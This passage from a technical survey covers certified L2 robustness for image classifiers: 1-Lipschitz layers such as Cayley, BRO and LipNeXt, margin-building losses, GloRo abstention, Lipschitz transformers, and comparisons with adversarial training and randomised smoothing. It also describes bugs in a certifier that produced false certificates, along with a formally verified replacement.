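Here $P$ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, and $W$ flips that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $P^2 = P$ and

$$W^\top W = (I - 2P)^2 = I - 4P + 4P = I.$$

With the single column $V = (1, 2)^\top$, the result is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

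a reflection, which the Cayley transform cannot produce. A BRO layer in turn cannot produce the rotation above, because its matrix is always symmetric, but two reflections in a row do make a rotation. The matrix that needs inverting, $V^\top V$, is only as large as the number of columns, which saves time and memory.

A closed formula also avoids the error that some rival methods introduce when they stop a series or iteration before it reaches exact orthogonality. Lai and colleagues found that one of these methods, LOT, lost orthogonality when they started training from a standard random initialisation, even with 64-bit numbers. An imperfectly orthogonal layer can invalidate a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

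Among the other families, BCOP builds orthogonal convolutions from small factors, and SOC builds them from a matrix exponential. LOT and Cholesky layers orthogonalise an unconstrained matrix. CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers constrain the weights and the activation function together.

### Convolutions

A convolution with an orthogonal kernel may not be orthogonal, because its windows can overlap. For example, take a one-dimensional filter that multiplies each pixel by 0.6 and its neighbour by 0.8, then adds them. Its kernel is orthogonal because the vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. But each pixel appears in two windows, so the convolution multiplies a constant row of pixels by 1.4, and a row that alternates between +1 and −1 by 0.2 in absolute value. Its singular values therefore range from 0.2 to 1.4.

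The Fourier transform breaks the task of orthogonalising a convolution into small pieces. As a single matrix, the whole convolution would have about 4.3 billion entries for a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels. The transform separates an image into patterns, or frequencies, two of which are the constant and alternating rows. A convolution never mixes different frequencies and only combines the channels at each one, so the full matrix becomes 1,024 separate 64-by-64 matrices. A map such as Cayley or BRO can make each of these orthogonal. The Fourier transform itself preserves lengths when suitably scaled, so the complete operation does too.

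This method treats the image as if its left edge were joined to its right edge. To reduce the effect, Lai and colleagues surround the image with zeros before the transform and usually cut the border off afterwards. Adding zeros leaves a vector's length unchanged and removing entries cannot increase it, so the bound still holds but is slightly loose.

The main drawback is the extra computation and memory required. Every layer needs a forward and an inverse transform, even after training, and the intermediate values are complex numbers. When Lai and colleagues tried different layers in the same architecture, they had to cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 2 for LOT and to 6 for Cayley to fit the networks into memory, but could keep all 12 for BRO.

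### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues removed convolutions from their network, LipNeXt, and moved the constraint into the optimiser. Each weight matrix $X$ starts out orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would break this, so the optimiser instead updates

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ comes from the gradient and changes sign when transposed. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. With two inputs, each update is a small rotation.

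Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but the updates in a large network are small. When $\Delta$ has a norm below 0.05, Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential by $I + \Delta + \Delta^2/2$, and they add terms for larger updates. Multiplying this short series by its transpose gives $I + \Delta^4/4$ instead of $I$, so one step changes a squared singular value by less than two millionths. The errors accumulate, though, because they always lengthen vectors. The optimiser therefore computes the singular value decomposition of each matrix once per pass through the training data and resets all its singular values to 1.

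LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels of the image by one pixel. A sixteenth of the channels moves in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges values and preserves lengths exactly. An orthogonal matrix $R$ mixes the channels before the shift and $R^\top$ undoes the mixing afterwards, so that different blocks shift different combinations. A second orthogonal matrix follows, then an activation function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, which keeps the slope at 1 or −1 everywhere. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

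Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is true for kernels that are small relative to the image, but the theorem omits that condition. To preserve lengths, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a small kernel has more than one non-zero entry, some shift leaves only the first and last of them overlapping, and their product cannot be zero. The theorem can fail when the kernel is as large as the image. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also preserves lengths. LipNeXt's guarantee still holds because it depends only on shifts preserving lengths.

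LipNeXt's simpler operations allowed Hu and colleagues to train much larger networks on ImageNet, with one and two billion parameters. The one-billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data on eight graphics processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt also trains with 16-bit numbers, which the Fourier-based layers cannot fully benefit from.

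### Losses that build margin

Even with a correct bound, a 1-Lipschitz network can have margins too small for a useful certificate. Training therefore has to raise the margin above $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ on as many images as possible.

The hinge loss does this directly:

$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt{2}L\epsilon - (Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i)\big).$$

A smoother alternative subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct logit and then applies cross-entropy at a temperature $t$:

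$$t \cdot \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{Z - m\,e_y}{t}\Big),\, y\Big),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A typical offset is $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. Lowering the correct logit has the same effect on the softmax as raising all the others, so with $t = 1$ this is Lipschitz-margin training again.

The temperature resembles the one in defensive distillation but has a very different effect. A distilled network can cancel a temperature of 100 by making its logits 100 times larger, without moving its decision boundary. A network with $L$ fixed at 1 cannot scale its logits freely, because its margin at an image is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance to the boundary. Once the margin reaches that limit, the network can widen it only by moving the boundary farther from the image.

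The temperature therefore determines which images influence training, just as its inverse $\tau$ did for Béthune and colleagues. A margin of 0.2 is enough to certify an image at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. If the nine other classes have equal logits and there is no offset, the correct class then has a probability of 0.12 at $t = 1$ and 0.86 at $t = 0.05$. At the higher temperature, a wider margin on such an image would therefore still lower the loss. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower accuracy on clean images. The certificate uses the logits themselves, without the temperature.

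#### An extra class for abstaining

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, which means "not certified". If $j$ is the ordinary prediction and $K_i$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of logit $i$, the extra logit is

$$Z_\perp = \max_{i \ne j}\big(Z_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\big).$$

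Within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input, logit $j$ can fall by at most $K_j\epsilon$ and logit $i$ can rise by at most $K_i\epsilon$. If $Z_j$ is larger than the extra logit $Z_\perp$, no class can overtake $j$ and the prediction is certified. For the logits (4, 1, 0) and $\epsilon = 0.141$, Lipschitz constants of 5 give an extra logit of 2.41, so the network predicts the first class. With constants of 15, the extra logit is 5.23 and the network abstains. A tighter version bounds the difference between two logits instead of bounding each one separately.

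The network can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The extra class is never the correct answer, so this loss penalises the network whenever its logits are too close together or its Lipschitz constants are too large. Leino and colleagues also used a loss with separate terms for accuracy and robustness, modelled on TRADES, which improved the results. They computed the constants by power iteration, which they ran to convergence after training.

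The method uses one constant for the whole input space, although certifying an image requires only a local one. Leino and colleagues prove that this need not reduce the number of certified images. If local constants certify some finite set of images, another classifier exists that certifies the same images with a single global constant. Its output grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so its slope is the same everywhere. The proof does not show that training will find such a classifier, but their measurements are encouraging. On CIFAR-10, the computed bound for a trained GloRo network was 15.8, and the steepest slope they could find was 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times the true constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues had estimated a factor of 40 for an ordinary network, so training against a bound evidently makes it tighter.

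#### Logit annealing

Some losses reward a wider margin without limit. Certificate regularisation, for example, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy loss on every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues object that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and should not spend it on images that are already safe. Their logit annealing loss is

$$-T\,(1-p_y)^\beta \log p_y,$$

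where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset and dividing by a temperature $T$. The factor $(1-p_y)^\beta$ fades out as an image becomes safe. With $\beta = 2$, it is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.01 at 0.9.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation also gave the most spread-out radii, with a variance of 0.100, against 0.080 for logit annealing and 0.073 for cross-entropy. This fits the idea that certificate regularisation widens some margins a lot and others little.

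Lai and colleagues support the loss with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the average margin loss. The bound is the network's error rate minus terms for its complexity and the sample size, so it is uninformative for an accurate network. The distances between classes also limit how large certified radii can be, but on CIFAR-10 this limit is much larger than the radii that certified networks reach.

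### Self-attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, pose a harder problem. Their central operation, self-attention, takes a list of vectors called tokens and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{x W_Q W_K^\top x^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\, x W_V,$$

where the rows of $x$ are the tokens, $d$ is their dimension, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices. The input appears both in the averaging weights and in the values being averaged, so its effects multiply.

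Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless something bounds its inputs. For example, take three tokens with the single values 0, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The token at 0 gives all three tokens equal attention weight, so its output is 0. If that token moves slightly towards $s$, the softmax shifts weight from $-s$ to $s$, and the output changes at a rate of $(2s^2+1)/3$. This rate is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, and it grows without limit. Layer normalisation has a similar problem, because it divides by the spread of a token's entries and can enormously amplify a token whose entries are nearly equal.

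Replacing the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance makes attention Lipschitz, but the known bound grows with the number of tokens. *LipShiFT* (2025) cites this difficulty as a reason to drop attention, and builds a certified image network from shifted channels, much as LipNeXt does. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes how to keep attention by deriving a 1-Lipschitz layer from downhill steps on a convex function.

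Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept attention close to its ordinary form and trained their models on text. They divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz, up to a constant factor, when each token has a root mean square of at most 1. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, removed layer normalisation, and capped the weight matrices after every update. Their bound uses the largest root mean square change in any token, so it is not an L2 bound on the whole input.

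A small model trained on Shakespeare worked well with a bound below 2. But at 145 million parameters, a model with a bound of 10 predicted only 21.2% of the next tokens in web text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to train on four times as much text and let the weight matrices have norms of up to 16, which raised the bound to $10^{264}$, too large to certify anything. Two matrices of norm 16 in one block can stretch a change by a factor of 227, and the factors multiply with depth. The real constant is probably far smaller, because the largest internal value they saw on a big batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

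The modified transformer trained steadily with limits on its weights, even though it lacked layer normalisation and two other common safeguards. It diverged when the limits were removed. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that its small internal values might also suit low-precision hardware, but they did not test this. Brau and colleagues see stable training as the main use of Lipschitz transformers so far, and know of none with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

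### What a certificate covers

For a given image and trained network, a certified L2 radius $r$ rules out every adversarial example at an L2 distance below $r$, regardless of what the attacker knows or how long they search. Gradient masking cannot produce a false certificate, because the proof uses a bound on the network's slope everywhere, not the gradients an attacker would compute. The proof assumes that this bound is correct and that arithmetic is exact.

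Protection in other norms is much weaker. The L2 length of a change is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its largest entry, where $d$ is now the number of pixel values, so an L2 radius of $r$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$. To cover the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, a network would need a certified L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on a standard ImageNet image. A radius of 0.141 does not cover switching a single colour value from 0 to 1, or ordinary changes such as moving the whole picture by a few pixels, which can be very large in L2 distance. One can derive certificates for other norms directly, but Leino and colleagues found that multiplying layer bounds gives a loose result in L-infinity.

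The certificate gives no information beyond its radius. The nearest adversarial example may lie just outside it or many times farther away, depending on how loose the bound is. A misclassified image can also have a valid certificate, and such errors can't be identified in use as they can on a labelled test set. A GloRo network can abstain on an image near its decision boundary, but a wrong prediction with a large margin passes the same check as a correct one.

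## Certified accuracy, comparison with adversarial training, and faulty certificates

In 2021 a network built from Cayley layers reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. By January 2026, LipNeXt had reached 81.7% at the same radius, with the help of artificially generated training images.

### Results on four datasets

The next table gives results that Hu and colleagues collected when they published LipNeXt. "Extra images" means the training set included pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three L2 radii.

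| Network | Clean images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRO (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO, extra images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Cayley (2021) | 43.3% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
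| BRO (2025) | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| BRO, extra images | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | |
| SLL (2023) | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| BRO (2025) | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy drops 11 percentage points between clean images and a radius of 36/255, and another 26 points by a radius of 108/255.

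The ranking also depends on the radius. Without extra images, a 2022 network of AOL layers certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, compared with LipNeXt's 43.3%, but it classifies only 71.6% of clean images correctly. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 45.9% at 108/255, more than the 256-million-parameter version in the table, but the larger version does better on clean images and at 36/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting to a small training set, so they added generated images.

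On ImageNet they trained separate networks for two radii, 36/255 and 1. LiResNet is an earlier residual design from the same research group.

| Network | Parameters | Clean (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRO (2025) | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
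| BRO, extra images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRO network trained with extra images, despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues report a lead of about three points over the BRO network trained without the extra images. The gain at radius 1 is much larger, but the only comparison at that radius is with a small, older network.

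Increasing model size still helps on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping sooner, since 128 blocks did no better than 64.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For the best CIFAR-10 LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255, it must lie between the certified accuracy of 81.7% and the clean accuracy of 92.7%. Attacking the network could lower the upper limit, but Hu and colleagues report no attack results.

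Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measured both certified robustness and robustness to actual attacks for a GloRo network on MNIST, with eight hidden layers of 128 units. At an L2 radius of 0.3, they certified 95.74% of the predictions on test images. They then attacked the network with FGSM, PGD and an iterative attack that uses momentum, and 97.46% of the predictions stayed the same under all three. Both figures count stable predictions, whether right or wrong. The remaining 172 of the 10,000 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

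Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed. For others, the certified radius may be shorter than the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain the second case geometrically. With two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the boundary, the score at an image cannot exceed the distance to the boundary. It equals that distance only if the score falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. If the boundary is 0.4 away and the score falls at an average rate of 0.5, the score is 0.2, so the certificate covers only half the distance. With more classes, the formula also assumes that the top logit falls as fast as its rival rises, which may not happen.

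An exact answer for every image would require complete verification, which either proves robustness at a given radius or produces a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so complete verification is impractical at the size of LipNeXt. The small gap on MNIST may not hold on harder datasets, because a radius of 0.3 is small compared with the distances between digits of different classes.

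### The best adversarially trained networks

In early 2024 the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench kept about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised this to 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. They trained their network on 500 million samples, some of them repeats. It is the 74% network that Brau and colleagues still considered the best in October 2026.

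To find out how much further the method could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, with the formula

$$\mathrm{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the fit determines the other values. In their version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Even with perfect generated images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

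The fit also showed that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation, about one point higher.

To investigate why accuracy would stop at 90%, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The people were right about 64% of the time. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. The attack had turned some images into convincing pictures of another class and left others with no recognisable class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as invalid unless two of the four participants, or one confident person, gave it the original label. Excluding the 727 invalid images raised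 the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The match between the fitted limit and the human result is suggestive, but the human study was tiny and the curve extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. There is better evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter what a small picture shows, so a perfect score on this test would not be desirable.

### Why the two figures are not comparable

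LipNeXt's 81.7% does not make it more robust than a network with 73.71% under AutoAttack, because the two tests allow very different changes. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's certified radius of 0.141. But an L2 change of 0.141 can move a single value by 36 steps, which the L-infinity limit of 8 steps forbids. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, and protection in one norm implies only a little in the other:

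| Robust to every change of | Therefore also robust to every change of |
|---|---|
| L2 size 36/255 (0.141) | L-infinity size 0.65/255 |
| L-infinity size 8/255 (0.031) | L2 size 8/255 (0.031) |

The first row shows why BCOP did so badly in Liang and Huang's L-infinity test. By the same arithmetic, an L2 change of 1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet image moves each value by only about two thirds of a step.

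LipNeXt's 81.7% is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, provided its certificates are valid, whereas the adversarially trained network's 73.71% is an upper bound. A fair comparison would require attacking both networks in the same norm at the same perturbation size.

### Randomised smoothing

Another way to obtain L2 certificates is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most common answers. The certified radius is

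$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues point out that this is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over noise limits how fast $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change to $1/\sigma$, however steep the original classifier is.

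The drawback is that the exact probabilities are unknown. Estimating them can take up to 100,000 runs of the network per image, and Leino and colleagues note that evaluations typically accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. On a test set of 10,000 images, that could mean about ten false certificates. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one run, with no such chance of error. According to Hu and colleagues, the computation required for smoothing has restricted most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer.

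### More training data

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less.

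This rate cannot hold for every dataset size. On CIFAR-100 the curve was almost flat when data was scarce, and on MNIST it flattened near 100%. Prach and Lampert offer an intuition for the range in between. If only the few training images most similar to a test image affect its classification, the chance that the $n$th training image is one of them is proportional to $1/n$, and the sum of these chances grows with the logarithm of $n$.

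They also investigated why robust networks need so much data. They split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Then they trained networks on images that contained only some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
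|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

An ordinary network can classify 85% of test images from components that hold only 2% of the variance. A robust network cannot rely on these components, because they are so faint that an attacker can overwrite them with a small change. It has to use stronger components, and the first row shows that the strongest ones generalise poorly.

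The networks were expressive enough to fit the data. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network trained without data augmentation reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at a radius of 1. A single convolutional design could reach either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on a setting in the loss, but no setting gave both.

Extra training data usually comes from generated images. They raised the BRO network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. LipNeXt with 256 million parameters gained 6 points at 36/255, and doubling its size added another 2.5. On ImageNet, the BRO network gained about 3 points.

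These gains are smaller than five points per doubling would predict. LipNeXt added about one million images to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10, which is more than four doublings and should have gained over 20 points. Prach and Lampert found that the benefit of generated images diminishes unless the network also grows, and suggested that lower image quality may be partly responsible. The million images also depend partly on other real data, because the model that filtered them was trained on 940 million images.

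### Certificates that were wrong

All the certified figures above depend on the software computing the Lipschitz bound correctly. Tobler and colleagues examined the code that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo networks and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The most damaging one involves layers with very small weights. Power iteration rescales its vector to length 1 after every step, and the code adds $10^{-9}$ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. This barely affects a vector of ordinary length. But if a layer has a single weight of $10^{-5}$, one step multiplies the vector by that weight twice and leaves a length of $10^{-10}$. Dividing by $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. The code's final estimate for this layer was $9.4 \times 10^{-6}$, below the true value of $10^{-5}$. Smaller weights make the error worse.

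To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's outputs and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. However, the estimate for the shrunken layer became far too small, and the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could publish such a network online as provably robust, and anyone who checked it with this code would be misled.

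Another error was in how the code handled ties. When computing the score for "not certified", it was supposed to leave out only the predicted class, but it left out every class whose logit equalled the highest one. If all the logits are equal, no classes remain to compare, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. An image that produces equal logits is exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an image by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found them for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

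Rounding caused the remaining failure. With weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic represents at full precision, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero. It then certified every output at every radius. Rounding had also helped make defensive distillation look robust.

### Upper bounds and verified code

Even with these bugs fixed, stopping power iteration early underestimates the spectral norm, which makes the certified radius too large. The errors multiply across layers, so an estimate that is 1% too low in each of eight layers makes the radius about 8% too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, power iteration may never reach the right answer.

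Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $M$ by $M^\top M$, which squares all the singular values. After $n$ rounds, the bound is

$$\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be less than the largest one. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, and the bound tightens. For the layer in the earlier example of power iteration, which multiplies one input by 3 and another by 1, the two methods give:

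| Rounds completed | Power iteration, equal starting values | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early therefore makes the certified radius too small, which is safe.

Tobler and colleagues built a new certifier around this method in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The program stores numbers as exact fractions. It shortens them to 16 decimal places after each round to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error to its answer. It also rounds square roots up. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices, and guarantees that the program certifies a prediction only if no change within the radius can alter it.

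They compared the new certifier with the original code on networks that they had trained in the normal way:

| Dataset and L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, original code | Certified, verified code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

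The original code overstated certified accuracy by at most 0.22 points here, so its flaws matter mainly when someone has manipulated the network or the input. Once the bounds have been computed, the verified code certifies each output in about 8 milliseconds.

The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its proof also treats the network's calculations as exact, although in practice the logits contain rounding errors. Rounding also affects LipNeXt, which trains with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant is therefore only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole process. For example, if rounding caused each of 64 successive matrices to lengthen vectors by 0.1%, the true constant could reach 1.07, and certified radii that assume a constant of 1 would be up to 7% too large.
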